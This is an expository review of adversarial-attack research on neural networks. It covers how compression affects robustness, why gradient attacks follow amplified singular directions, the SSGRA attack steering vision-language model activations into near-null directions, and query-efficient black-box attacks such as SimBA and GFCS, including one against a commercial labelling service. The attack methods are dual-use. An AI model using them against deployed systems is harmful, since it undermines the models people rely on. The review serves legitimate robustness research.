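Langenberg and colleagues didn't fix the scale of the weights, and both of their penalties shrink them. If a penalty raises the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm from 0.3 to 0.5 but halves the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm falls from 0.30 to 0.25 of the original Frobenius norm. Barsbey and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off with ordinary group lasso, which also shrinks weights. Robustness rose slightly at very low penalties, then fell at higher ones as concentration outweighed the smaller scale. The harm also appeared in ResNet18 with ordinary weight decay, so it doesn't require a fixed norm.

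The penalties may also have removed weights that did nothing useful. Langenberg and colleagues report that the first layer of their ordinary MNIST network looked like noise, and that adversarial training and the penalties gave it clearer patterns. Many pixels at the edge of MNIST images are nearly always black, so ordinary training would leave their weights near their random starting values, as in the model of Melamed and colleagues. A theorem in the 2019 paper fits this account. If a linear classifier's data lie in a subspace, projecting its weights onto that subspace doesn't change its accuracy, and can't reduce its robustness to per-pixel attacks as long as the weights don't become less sparse by the paper's measure. Barsbey and colleagues likewise expect that compression could help by closing off directions outside the data.

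The L1 penalty probably helped in another way, by reducing the sum of absolute weights, which limits how far a per-pixel attack can move a linear classifier's score. In the MNIST network, the L1 penalty alone lowered both the effective rank and the success of attacks, so that part of the study doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Barsbey and colleagues found that L1 regularisation could offset the harm from neuron compressibility under per-pixel attacks, as their bound predicts, but not the harm from spectral compressibility under Euclidean attacks.

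The degree of compression also matters. Guo and colleagues found that moderate sparsity improved robustness but extreme sparsity reduced it, and Barsbey and colleagues sometimes saw a small gain before the decline. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, raising the learning rate also improved robustness at first, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the network's weight began to concentrate in fewer neurons. The studies are hard to place on one scale, however. The first layer of Langenberg and colleagues' MNIST network had only 20 neurons, so its rank could never exceed 20, while Barsbey and colleagues compressed layers with 2,000 neurons.

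Weak attacks could explain part of the earlier optimism, but probably not all of it. Langenberg and colleagues used both one-step and 20-step gradient attacks, at a fifth of the per-pixel budget that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on MNIST. Guo and colleagues used one-step attacks for per-pixel changes but stronger iterative attacks for Euclidean ones. Barsbey and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of several. Repeating the 2019 experiment with these attacks, with and without fixing the Frobenius norm, would show how much of the disagreement comes from scale.

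Newer work has not settled the question. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) associates higher effective rank with greater robustness to injected noise, whereas Langenberg and colleagues found the reverse for adversarial attacks. Robustness to noise differs from robustness to attacks, so both results can be true.

### Reducing the harm

A network trained to be compressible can be more robust after pruning than an ordinary network pruned by the same amount. Barsbey and colleagues pruned two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one ordinary and one trained to be compressible. The compressible network never matched the robust accuracy of the unpruned ordinary one. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary network lost both clean and robust accuracy much faster, and the compressible network ended up ahead. If they fine-tuned the networks after pruning, robustness fell much faster than clean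 accuracy as pruning increased, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples.

They tried several remedies based on the bound. They chose how much to prune from each layer so that every layer lost the same share ε of its weight, instead of the same share of its filters. They also penalised differences among the largest 5% of filters during training, which lowers the spread β without making the network less compressible. Together, these two changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. Penalising the overlap between one layer's top output directions and the next layer's top input directions also made compressible networks more robust. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes a related approach, keeping the singular values of low-rank layers closer together.

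Barsbey and colleagues also examined two existing methods designed to preserve robustness during pruning. Neither explicitly limits operator norms, but both produced networks with lower norms than their baselines. Adversarial training can't be the only cause of the lower norms, because one of the methods doesn't use it. Even so, the researchers doubt that any remedy can completely remove the danger of concentrating a network's weight in a few places. They suggest combining moderate pruning or rank reduction with other ways of shrinking a network, such as storing its weights at lower precision.

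## Are the dangerous directions those a layer amplifies or those it suppresses?

In the compressible networks of Barsbey and colleagues, attacks clustered on the directions that a layer amplifies most. But an attack published in July 2026 steers the activations of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, into the directions that a layer amplifies least, and it disrupts one of these models far more than earlier attacks do. This is surprising because a layer with a gain of 0.001 along a direction passes on only a thousandth of whatever arrives there. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the change an attacker makes to an image and the second concerns the whole activation that reaches a layer inside the network.

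### Why gradient attacks find amplified directions

Most white-box attacks improve a perturbation over several steps. At each step, the attack runs the network forwards to see how the outputs have moved, then uses derivatives to find the pixel changes that would move them further. Near an image, the forward pass multiplies the perturbation by the Jacobian J, and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose Jᵀ. Roth and colleagues note that this closely resembles the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's top singular vector by multiplying by J and Jᵀ in turn.

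Each round of the power method multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ². The matrix in the earlier example has 10,000 inputs, one singular value of 50 and the rest equal to about 0.87. A random perturbation of length 1 has a component of about 0.01 along the top direction. After one round, that component is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, while all the others together have a length of about 0.76, so one round is enough to find a direction that random testing would almost never find. The search takes longer when the largest singular values are close together. If they are 2 and 1.8 and the starting components are equal, ten rounds make the first component only about eight times the second.

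This would explain why the CIFAR-10 perturbations that Roth and colleagues examined aligned most strongly with the top right-singular vectors. They computed all the singular vectors for 200 test images, and found no such alignment with the singular vectors of a random network.

Some of this alignment is built into the method. If the attack wants to move the outputs in direction u, the backward pass gives

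Jᵀu = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ·u)vᵢ,

which weights every right singular vector by its singular value. For the matrix diag(1.9, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36), even a u that favours no output gives a perturbation with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the top direction. Near-null directions get almost no weight. The alignment therefore shows where a gradient search goes, and the changed labels show that it finds real failures there. It can't show that the directions it passes over are safe.

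### Adversarial training as a limit on the greatest gain

A better test is to change the gain and measure robustness. If every perturbation of length up to ε stays inside one region where the network is linear, the outputs can move by at most εσ₁. Training the network to limit this worst-case movement is then the same as adding a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image.

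Roth and colleagues prove a more general version of this equivalence, in which the input change and the output change can each be measured by the sum of absolute values, Euclidean length or the largest absolute value. The theorem requires that all allowed perturbations lie in one linear region, that the attack maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed class scores, and that its step size be infinite, so that each step keeps only the newest gradient.

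Ordinary adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. It usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the scores along the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and this may not be the output direction with the greatest gain. To test how well the equivalence holds in practice, the researchers trained networks without adversarial examples, instead penalising σ₁ at the training images. They set the penalty's strength so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarially trained networks. The two training methods then gave equal robustness to a ten-step attack, for both a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide ResNet.

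This is the best evidence that large gains cause vulnerability in image classifiers, because the experiment changed the gains directly. It doesn't isolate the effect of the top direction, since both training methods also lowered many other singular values. The power-method view also explains an older observation, that training against one-step attacks protects poorly against attacks with many steps. One backward pass starts from the output direction the loss supplies, and several rounds may be necessary to reach the direction with the greatest gain.

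### Targeted attacks can need weak directions

An attacker who wants a particular output has less freedom than one who wants any error. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) studied an extreme case in which the attacker chooses K classes and their order. For example, the attacker might need the network to give a picture of a dog the top three labels "car", "tree" and "table", in that order.

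The method replaces the network with its linear approximation near the current image. The desired ranking becomes a set of inequalities, Aδ ≤ b, where δ is the change to the pixels and each row of A describes how the difference between two scores changes with the pixels. The method then looks for the shortest δ that satisfies them. Any part of δ perpendicular to all the rows of A adds length without changing the ranking in this approximation, so the shortest δ is a combination of the right singular vectors of A with nonzero singular values. The method takes this step, recomputes A at the new image and repeats.

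The published derivation then multiplies both sides of the inequalities by an orthogonal matrix, which doesn't preserve inequalities in general. This affects how the combination is calculated, but not the conclusion about which vectors it contains.

The result gives limited support to the view that the dangerous directions are those a layer amplifies most, because it allows any direction with a nonzero gain. A demanding target can even require a perturbation mostly along a weak direction. If the matrix is diag(2, 0.5) and the attacker needs both outputs to rise by 1, the perturbation must be (0.5, 2), which moves four times as far along the weaker direction. The small number of directions is also little evidence about the network, because the limit is set by how many scores the attacker tries to control. In the experiments, A had six rows for each target class, so an attack with one target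 used at most six directions at each step, and an attack with 30 targets used at most 180.

The attack worked well on four ImageNet classifiers. Paniagua and colleagues compared it with an earlier method that first chooses a change to the network's last representation and then looks for pixels to produce it. On a ResNet-50, with 20 target classes and 60 steps, both methods succeeded about 83% of the time, but the new method's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 3.7, compared with 10.1 for the earlier method. With 30 targets, the new method succeeded 66.4% of the time and the earlier one 20.8%. On one vision transformer with five targets, the new method succeeded less often (57.1% compared with 99.8%), though its perturbations were much smaller.

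### Small gains can hide a vulnerability

The work on bottom directions began with a difficulty in attacking autoencoders, which Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*. These networks compress an image and then reconstruct it, and an attacker tries to distort the reconstruction as much as possible. The attack's gradient must travel back through every layer, and each layer shrinks the parts of the gradient that lie along its weak directions. If too little of the gradient reaches the pixels, the attack stalls and the network looks more robust than it is.

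Their remedy multiplies the distortion of the final output, δ*, by the sum of the distortions at the intermediate layers, Σδₖ. By the product rule, the gradient of this objective is

(Σδₖ)∇δ* + δ*Σ∇δₖ.

When the gradient of the final distortion vanishes, the second term can still guide the attack from layers closer to the input. On NVAE, an autoencoder with near-zero singular values in many layers, a single perturbation for all images distorted the outputs 38% to 57% more than the best earlier attack. On DiffAE, where only the last encoder layer had near-zero singular values, it distorted them 14% to 16% more. The attack improved little on two of the three autoencoders without very small singular values, as expected from this explanation, but it improved by up to 12.7% on the third. Ramanaik and colleagues conclude that the method must also help in some other way.

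In this account, bottom directions make an attack harder to find but don't cause the failure. The paper says that attacks on autoencoders mostly exploit large singular values. It also assesses each layer by its largest and smallest singular values, which only roughly indicate how much gradient is lost. For example, a layer whose smallest singular value is 0 and whose other 999 are 1 removes on average only 0.1% of the squared length of a random gradient.

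### Steering activations into bottom directions

Ramanaik and three co-authors make a stronger claim in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, where bottom directions become a place to attack. A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors, called tokens, and passes them with the words of a question through the layers of a language model. For the N tokens h₁ … h_N entering a layer, the researchers measure alignment with a chosen set of k right singular vectors as

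Ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vⱼ·hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖)².

This is the average share of a token's squared length that lies along those k directions. It equals 100% if the tokens lie entirely in the span of those directions. For random vectors with 4,000 dimensions, the expected share along any ten directions is 0.25%.

Their attack, SSGRA, raises Ψ for the bottom directions of selected layers. It can also lower the similarity between clean and perturbed activations, which is the sole objective of an earlier attack called BSA. A weight balances the two objectives. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tuned weight on the BSA part was zero, so SSGRA used only spectral alignment. The researchers chose the layers by trying each one on a small validation set and keeping those that gave the strongest attack.

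They tested three models on 100 ImageNet images with the question "What is shown in the image?" and per-pixel budgets from 0.002 to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They scored each answer by its similarity to the model's answer for the clean image, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. BERTScore estimates similarity of meaning, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order. The table gives average scores at a budget of 0.005 and the share of layers outside the attention blocks whose smallest singular value is below 0.001.

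| Model | Layers below 0.001 | BERTScore, best earlier attack | BERTScore, SSGRA | ROUGE-L, best earlier attack | ROUGE-L, SSGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% | 0.845 | 0.724 | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.291 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.228 | 0.221 |

Across all budgets, SSGRA lowered Qwen's BERTScore by 7.9% to 19.7% relative to the best of six earlier attacks. Its ROUGE-L score fell by at least 30.5% and, at the largest budgets, by about 95%. (The paper's headline figure of 97.93% doesn't match its scores, which give 87.9% for that budget.) At a budget of 0.005, ROUGE-L precision averaged 0.205 and recall averaged 0.005. Precision divides the words in common by the length of the new answer, and recall divides them by the length of the original. Many of Qwen's answers had therefore probably shrunk to a few words.

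The gains on LLaVA were smaller, at most 7.5% in BERTScore and 18.9% in ROUGE-L, and an earlier attack was slightly stronger at a budget of 0.0025. On Gemma 3, the largest gains were 0.80% and 3.07%. A gain of 0.80% is about 0.007 BERTScore points. The standard deviation between images was 0.03 to 0.04, so each average over 100 images has a standard error of 0.003 to 0.004. The Gemma results are therefore almost no evidence that the new attack is better.

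### Bottom directions compared with top ones

In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran SSGRA on Qwen twice, changing only whether it targeted the bottom or the top directions. Targeting the bottom directions severely disrupted the answers, while targeting the top ones did only minor damage. This makes it unlikely that the attack succeeds merely because its objective acts on intermediate layers, where gradients may be easier to follow.

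The comparison has two weaknesses. First, if both versions used the layers that had worked best for the bottom version, the test favoured that version. Second, a trained layer probably amplifies the directions along which ordinary activations vary, so steering an activation towards them may change it little. Steering it in any unfamiliar direction might do as much damage as steering it towards the bottom directions. An attack using random directions, or ones with middling singular values, would show whether low gain itself matters.

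A second line of evidence comes from BSA, which has no spectral term. After BSA perturbed 100 images, the share of the activations' squared length in the bottom ten directions rose at the inputs to two kinds of layer in the models' feed-forward blocks, while the share in the top ten stayed the same or fell. The paper interprets this as attacks naturally tending to move towards directions that lose information.

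The drift might simply be a result of scrambling the activations, since BSA makes them as unlike the clean ones as it can. If clean activations have 0.1% of their squared length in the bottom ten of 4,000 directions, anything that scrambles them will tend to raise this share towards the 0.25% expected by chance. Random noise that changed the activations by the same amount would be a suitable control. The drift was also missing in the attention layers, which the paper attributes to their more complicated transformations.

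*The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* found contrary evidence in text. It tested whether attacks that alter words or characters move inputs into ill-conditioned regions, where the largest and smallest gains differ greatly. In early transformer layers, attacked inputs instead had lower condition numbers, meaning more even gains. Ranking inputs by condition number separated attacked from unattacked text with an AUC of 0.72 for one attack and 0.75 for another, where 0.5 is chance. For a third attack, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The experiment measured how gains vary from input to input, whereas Ψ measures where an activation lies relative to fixed weights, so the two results can both be correct. But the text result makes it harder to argue that attacks in general exploit poor conditioning.

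### Do near-null directions explain which models fail?

The vision-language paper explains the differences between models by the number of near-null directions each one has. It says that Qwen has the highest proportion, and therefore the most to attack, and that Gemma has the lowest. Its table supports the claim about Gemma, but it shows that LLaVA has a larger share of affected layers than Qwen at every threshold from 0.01 down to 0.000001. Even so, SSGRA gained far less on LLaVA than on Qwen.

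The table also counts layers rather than directions. A layer is included if its smallest singular value is below the threshold, regardless of how many of its directions are that weak. A model with ten affected layers and one near-null direction in each would therefore have a higher count than a model with five affected layers and 200 in each, even though the second model has a hundred times as many near-null directions. Qwen could still have the most such directions, but this can't be determined from the published counts. The counts may also miss directions that a layer discards completely. A layer with more inputs than outputs always has some of these, even if none of its listed singular values is small.

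The number may not matter much anyway, because SSGRA targets a fixed number of bottom directions in each layer. Even with perfect counts, three models would be too few to establish a relationship, since they also differ in image encoder, training data and size.

### How normalisation could make a suppressed direction matter

The paper's rationale comes from inverse problems, such as reconstructing a medical image from scanner measurements. A small singular value is dangerous in these problems because reconstruction divides by it. If a scanner records one feature with a gain of 0.01, an error of 0.03 in the measurement becomes an error of 3 in the reconstruction. But a vision-language model applies its layers forward rather than inverting them, so a small gain makes a layer less sensitive in that direction.

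A two-dimensional calculation, not a measurement of any of these models, shows how a suppressed direction could still do harm. Suppose the layer is W = diag(1, 0.01) and the clean activation is (1, 0), so the output is (1, 0). Adding (0, 3) to the activation gives (1, 3), which changes the output only slightly, to (1, 0.03).

If the network rescales each activation to length 1 before the layer, the vector (1, 3), which has length √10, becomes about (0.32, 0.95), and the output is about (0.32, 0.01). The first output has fallen from 1 to 0.32. The layer almost removes the added component, but that component still reduces the first output because it increases the length by which both components are divided. Transformers usually apply this kind of normalisation before their attention and feed-forward blocks.

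An attack could also reduce the first output without any rescaling, by removing most of the useful component. For example, an attack that produced the vector (0.1, 0.3) would reduce the first output to 0.1. Ψ doesn't distinguish this vector from (1, 3) because it divides by each activation's length, so both have 90% alignment with the bottom direction. Reporting the activations' lengths before normalisation would distinguish these cases.

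The example also does not explain why bottom directions should be worse than others. If W were diag(1, 1), adding (0, 3) before normalisation would still reduce the first output to 0.32, while the second would rise to 0.95. Raising a layer's smallest gains, as the paper tentatively suggests for defence, would therefore not restore the lost signal. With a low gain, however, nothing replaces that signal, so the layer's whole output becomes weak, which would fit Qwen's very short answers. The normalisation account does not easily explain the results for attention layers. They usually receive normalised activations too, yet BSA caused no drift towards their bottom directions.

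### A measured case in GPT-2

GPT-2, an early language model, contains a mechanism similar to the one in this calculation. Its final matrix converts an activation with 768 dimensions into scores for 50,257 possible next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the matrix's singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, which leaves roughly a dozen near-null directions. Certain neurons with large weights write almost exclusively to these directions, which lengthens the activation without directly changing the scores.

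The extra length has its effect through normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 Medium with versions retrained to work without its normalisation steps. Removing the three most important of these neurons substantially changed the original model's loss but had almost no effect on the versions without normalisation.

In GPT-2, however, the neurons mostly change how confident the model is and rarely which token it ranks first. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number preserves their order. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the model gives the first a probability of 73%. Multiplying both scores by 0.32 lowers this to 58%, but the first token still ranks first. To make a model describe the wrong object, an attack would have to act earlier, where a weakened signal competes with others or passes through a nonlinear unit. The evidence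 from GPT-2 therefore supports the mechanism, but not the claim that it causes wrong answers.

### Amplified first, suppressed later

The calculation also assumes that an attacker can add a component three times as long as the original activation. With pixel changes of around 1%, this is possible only if the layers before the normalisation step greatly amplify the perturbation. Suppose those layers act as diag(1, 300) on an input of (1, 0). A perturbation of (0, 0.01) then produces the activation (1, 3), and the first output falls to 0.32 as before.

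The attacker has used the top direction of the earlier layers to reach the bottom direction of the later one. The whole network's Jacobian at the clean input is diag(0, 3), so the perturbation lies along the network's top singular direction, as Roth and colleagues would expect. But the Jacobian predicts a change of only 0.03 in the second output and none in the first. Near the clean input, the drop in the first output grows with the square of the perturbation's length. A perturbation a tenth as long would lower that output by only about 4%.

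Singular values computed at the clean image could therefore identify the right direction but badly underestimate the damage, and one layer's weights alone could make the direction look harmless. Testing whether SSGRA works this way would require measuring how strongly the earlier layers amplify its perturbations, then repeating the attack with each token's normalisation factor fixed at its clean-image value. If normalisation is responsible, most of the damage should disappear.

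## How do attackers use a small subspace?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its gradient, the pixel change that moves a score fastest, in a single backward pass. An attacker who can only send images and read the model's outputs has to measure the gradient one direction at a time, using one query for each. Searching a small subspace takes fewer queries, but it helps only if the model is sensitive to some directions in that subspace.

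### The cost of measuring a gradient

Suppose the model returns a score s(x), such as the probability of the correct class. For a direction q of length 1 and a small step h, the finite difference

(s(x + hq) − s(x)) / h

approximates the slope of the score along q. After one query for s(x), each direction takes one more, so a full gradient in d dimensions takes d + 1 queries. A colour image with 224 pixels per side has d = 150,528. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 images for Google's image-labelling service. At that price, one gradient for one image would have cost about $226, compared with $1.50 in a subspace of 1,000 dimensions.

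Measuring the gradient only within the subspace takes less work, but it finds only the part of the gradient that lies there. In a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions, that part has about 8% of the gradient's length. By the rule that Godfrey and colleagues tested, the attacker then needs about 12 times the usual Euclidean budget. If a subspace of the same size captured half the gradient's length, the attacker would need only twice the usual budget.

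Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, tested attacks in random subspaces against a network trained on CIFAR-10, allowing 2,000 queries per image. Increasing the subspace beyond 500 dimensions barely changed the failure rate or the number of queries. At 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, close to its failure rate in the full 3,072-dimensional space.

A short calculation explains why they gained so little. Their attack tries one random direction at a time. A random k-dimensional subspace captures a part of the gradient with about √(k/d) of its full length, and a random direction within the subspace has an overlap of about 1/√k with that part. The product is about 1/√d, which doesn't depend on k. A query is therefore as effective in a random subspace as in the whole space, and attackers gain only if they choose a subspace that captures more of the gradient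 than a random one does.

### Single pixels and low frequencies

Guo and colleagues' SimBA attack starts changing the input before it has measured a whole gradient. It picks a random direction from a perpendicular set and tries a step of length ε along it. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. Because the directions are perpendicular and SimBA never uses one twice, T kept steps produce a perturbation of length ε√T.

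In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. With ε = 0.2, SimBA fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an average of 1,665 queries and perturbations with an average length of 3.98. A perturbation of that length changes about 400 colour values, less than 0.3% of those in the image. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) mistakenly gives the number of coordinates changed as 1,665, which is the number of queries.

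These steps are far from the best ones. In a linear model whose gradient entries follow a normal distribution, T randomly chosen steps with the right signs have an overlap of about 0.8√(T/d) with the gradient. For T = 400 this is 4%, so the perturbation is about 24 times as long as the shortest one. SimBA still works because the shortest perturbations that fool ordinary networks are so small. Guo and colleagues say that an attacker close to the boundary doesn't need to be very careful about direction.

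A second version replaces single pixels with cosine waves that spread across the image. It begins with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds more if those run out. In a test on ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the probability of the correct class when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The median number of queries fell from 944 to 582, and the average perturbation length from 3.98 to 3.06.

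Restricting the search to low frequencies made some images harder to attack. When Guo and colleagues tried to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, the low-frequency version needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the pixel version. But it failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, whose images have far fewer dimensions, low frequencies gave no advantage.

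Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's service, which returned only its top labels and their probabilities. SimBA removed the original top three labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the quoted price. This result applies to the service as it was in 2019. SimBA is still in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline.

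### Directions from substitute models

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so one network's gradient should be a useful guide to another's. Yan and colleagues compared subspaces spanned by the gradients of up to nine substitute networks with random subspaces of the same size. The substitutes' gradients captured more of the attacked network's gradient than the random subspaces did, and attacks that used them failed less often.

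At each step, the full method picks one substitute model at random and computes its gradient at the current image. It then uses two queries to decide how far to move its running estimate of the true gradient in that direction. The method also switches off some of the substitute's units at random, so that each substitute can supply more than one direction. Adding random vectors instead didn't help. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the attack needed a median of 96 queries and failed on 1.1% of images. The best earlier method in the comparison needed 222 and failed on 4.2%.

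Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, rely on substitutes even more heavily. Their method, GFCS, steps directly along a substitute's gradient until this stops helping, then tries random mixtures of the gradients of the substitute's class scores. These gradients are the rows of the substitute's Jacobian, so with 1,000 classes they span at most 1,000 of the 268,203 dimensions of an Inception-v3 input image.

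The attack relies heavily on the second stage when there is only one substitute. With a ResNet-152 as the substitute, the first stage alone fooled Inception-v3 on only 38.25% of images, while both stages together fooled it on 98.60%. With four substitutes, the first stage alone reached 80.20%. A single gradient from a substitute often fails to fool the target, but the larger space of directions to which the substitute responds nearly always contains one that works.

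The table shows published results for attacks that accept any wrong label. All the attacked networks had ordinary training.

| Attack | Directions searched | Network attacked | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Single pixel values | ResNet-50 | 944 | 98.6% |
| SimBA | Low frequencies | ResNet-50 | 582 | 97.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | Substitutes' gradients | Inception-v3 | 96 | 98.9% |
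| GFCS, one substitute | Substitute's gradient, then its other score gradients | Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% |
| GFCS, one substitute | Substitute's gradient, then its other score gradients | ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% |

Better directions explain only part of the fall in queries, because the later attacks were also allowed larger perturbations. SimBA's perturbations had an average length of about 4 or less. GFCS allowed lengths up to about 12 on ResNet-50 and 16 on Inception-v3, and the per-pixel limit of Yan and colleagues allows lengths up to about 26. Step size also matters. When Lord and colleagues made the steps ten times as long in a version of SimBA that already used a substitute, the median number of queries on VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15.

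A fairer comparison ran SimBA with several fixed sets of directions under the same budget as GFCS. One set consisted of the singular vectors of a matrix of adversarial gradients for many images, which earlier work on universal perturbations had used to find shared directions. These worked better than single pixels or the principal components of ordinary images, but no better than low-frequency directions. GFCS was far more efficient than all of them. An attacker therefore gains much more from a gradient computed at the image under attack than from directions that many images share.

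Yan's method and GFCS require more of the attacker than SimBA, which needs only the probabilities that the model returns. They also need a substitute model that recognises the same classes, although Yan and colleagues found that they could train useful substitutes on a small set of images that were not in the attacked model's training data. Lord and colleagues take no position on whether a real attacker would have both the probabilities and a substitute.

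### A learned search space

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) relaxed both requirements. They computed the gradients of a pretrained DenseNet-121 on up to 9,000 images and gave more weight to the pixels that had most influenced its decisions. They then trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct these gradients. Existing black-box attacks can draw random directions from the compressed space, and the decoder turns each one into an image-sized pattern.

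Most of their tests used attacks that rely only on the model's predicted label. One of these, HopSkipJump, starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class and gradually moves it closer to the original. On a ResNet-50 that identifies birds, using the learned space reduced the median length of the final perturbation from 2.64 to 0.82. The median fell from 1.63 to 1.07 on a vision transformer for ImageNet, but only from 2.94 to 2.51 on a car classifier. Ordinary HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to fool the bird classifier on a third of the images with perturbations of length 2, while the new version needed fewer than 1,000.

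The attacker can build the subspace from images quite unlike the victim model's training images. For a bird classifier trained from scratch, gradients computed on photographs of faces led to a median perturbation length of about 0.75, compared with 0.58 for gradients on varied ImageNet photographs and 1.81 for ordinary HopSkipJump. The attacker therefore needs only the labels the model outputs, a public network and a collection of images.

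Liu and colleagues explain these results by arguing that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank, but they use the term in two senses. Their proof shows that if the network is linear near an image, the shortest perturbation that changes the label lies in the span of the Jacobian's rows. For any classifier, this span has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. The span changes from image to image, so the proof doesn't show that one small subspace works for many images. Per-pixel attacks that keep only the sign of each gradient entry can also produce perturbations outside this span.

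Their measurements instead treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix of pixel values and examine its singular values. A single direction in image space can have any rank as a matrix. For example, a perturbation that brightens a diagonal line of pixels has full rank, while one that brightens a horizontal stripe has rank 1.

When the researchers kept only the largest 20% of singular values, the median length of successful perturbations rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. The space to search is still large, since a 224-by-224 matrix with 45 nonzero singular values has about 18,000 degrees of freedom, more than a third of the original 50,176. The small increase in length may mainly reflect the smoothness of the perturbations, because smooth patterns usually have a few large singular values.

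Another of their experiments weakens the link to a small linear subspace. When they applied principal component analysis to gradients from the same images and network, the resulting subspace worked about as well as using no subspace. The autoencoder is nonlinear, so the directions it produces need not fill a linear subspace.

### Savings for an attacker with the weights

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the slope of the loss with respect to all 150,528 input values in one backward pass, so a smaller search space saves no queries. It can still save memory, which matters most in adversarial training, where the defender has to attack whole batches of images. Liu and colleagues calculate that the attack stores 3Bmnc numbers for a batch of B images, each m by n pixels with c colour channels. Writing each channel of the perturbation as the product of an m-by-r matrix and an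 r-by-n matrix reduces this to 3B(m + n)rc.

For images with 224 pixels per side, r = 10 reduces the storage to 9% of the original, r = 45 reduces it to 40%, and r = 112 saves nothing. The factor of 3 is consistent with an optimiser that stores two running averages alongside the perturbation, but the basic projected-gradient attack doesn't store these averages. In large networks, the activations stored for the backward pass usually take much more memory than the perturbation.

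This form saves little time per step, because the backward pass still has to compute a gradient for every pixel before the attack can update the two smaller matrices. The attack could still finish sooner if it needed fewer steps. Liu and colleagues derive the memory saving but leave low-rank adversarial training to future work.

### When a subspace must contain an attack

Dohmatob and colleagues looked for conditions under which a fixed subspace V is certain to contain successful perturbations for many inputs. They considered a two-class classifier that chooses the first class when f(x) > 0. Their conditions concern three properties of f at inputs in the first class.

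The first is alignment. V is (α, δ)-viable if at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have a gradient with at least a fraction α of its length inside V. The second is the strength of the gradient, which must have length at least β for a share 1 − γ of inputs. The third is smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If ε is at most αβ/L, then on average

fooling rate ≥ P(margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

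The margin is f(x) divided by the length of the gradient, which is the distance to the boundary if f is linear.

In the proof, the input moves a distance ε along the gradient's projection onto V, in the direction that lowers f. If the gradient were constant, f would fall by at least αε times the gradient's length. Curvature can reduce this fall by at most Lε²/2, which the limit on ε keeps below half the fall. The remaining fall is enough to cross the boundary whenever the margin is at most αε/2. For example, suppose α = 0.5, ε = 4, δ and γ are both 0.05, and 80% of inputs have a margin of at most 1. Then V contains a successful perturbation for at least 70% of all inputs.

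Random subspaces satisfy the alignment condition, but only with a small α. For k = 1,000 and d = 150,528, α is about 0.07 with δ near 0.001. A subspace built from the gradients can allow a much larger α. After scaling each gradient to length 1, let s be the average share of its squared length that lies along the top k shared directions. The span of those directions satisfies the condition for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, δ is about 0.13. With s = 0.5 and the same α, δ is about 0.67, so the guarantee is weak.

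Curvature further weakens the guarantee when α is small. Because the theorem also limits ε, it covers only inputs whose margin is at most α²/2 times the ratio of gradient length to L. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.07 reduces this maximum margin about fiftyfold. For random subspaces, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the network is very nearly linear around its inputs.

The theorem shows that a successful perturbation exists in V, but not that an attacker can find it with few queries. The perturbation may differ for every input, and the proof constructs it from the gradient. An attacker without the weights would have to measure the gradient's k components or search another way. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind query-saving attacks but does not predict how many queries they need.

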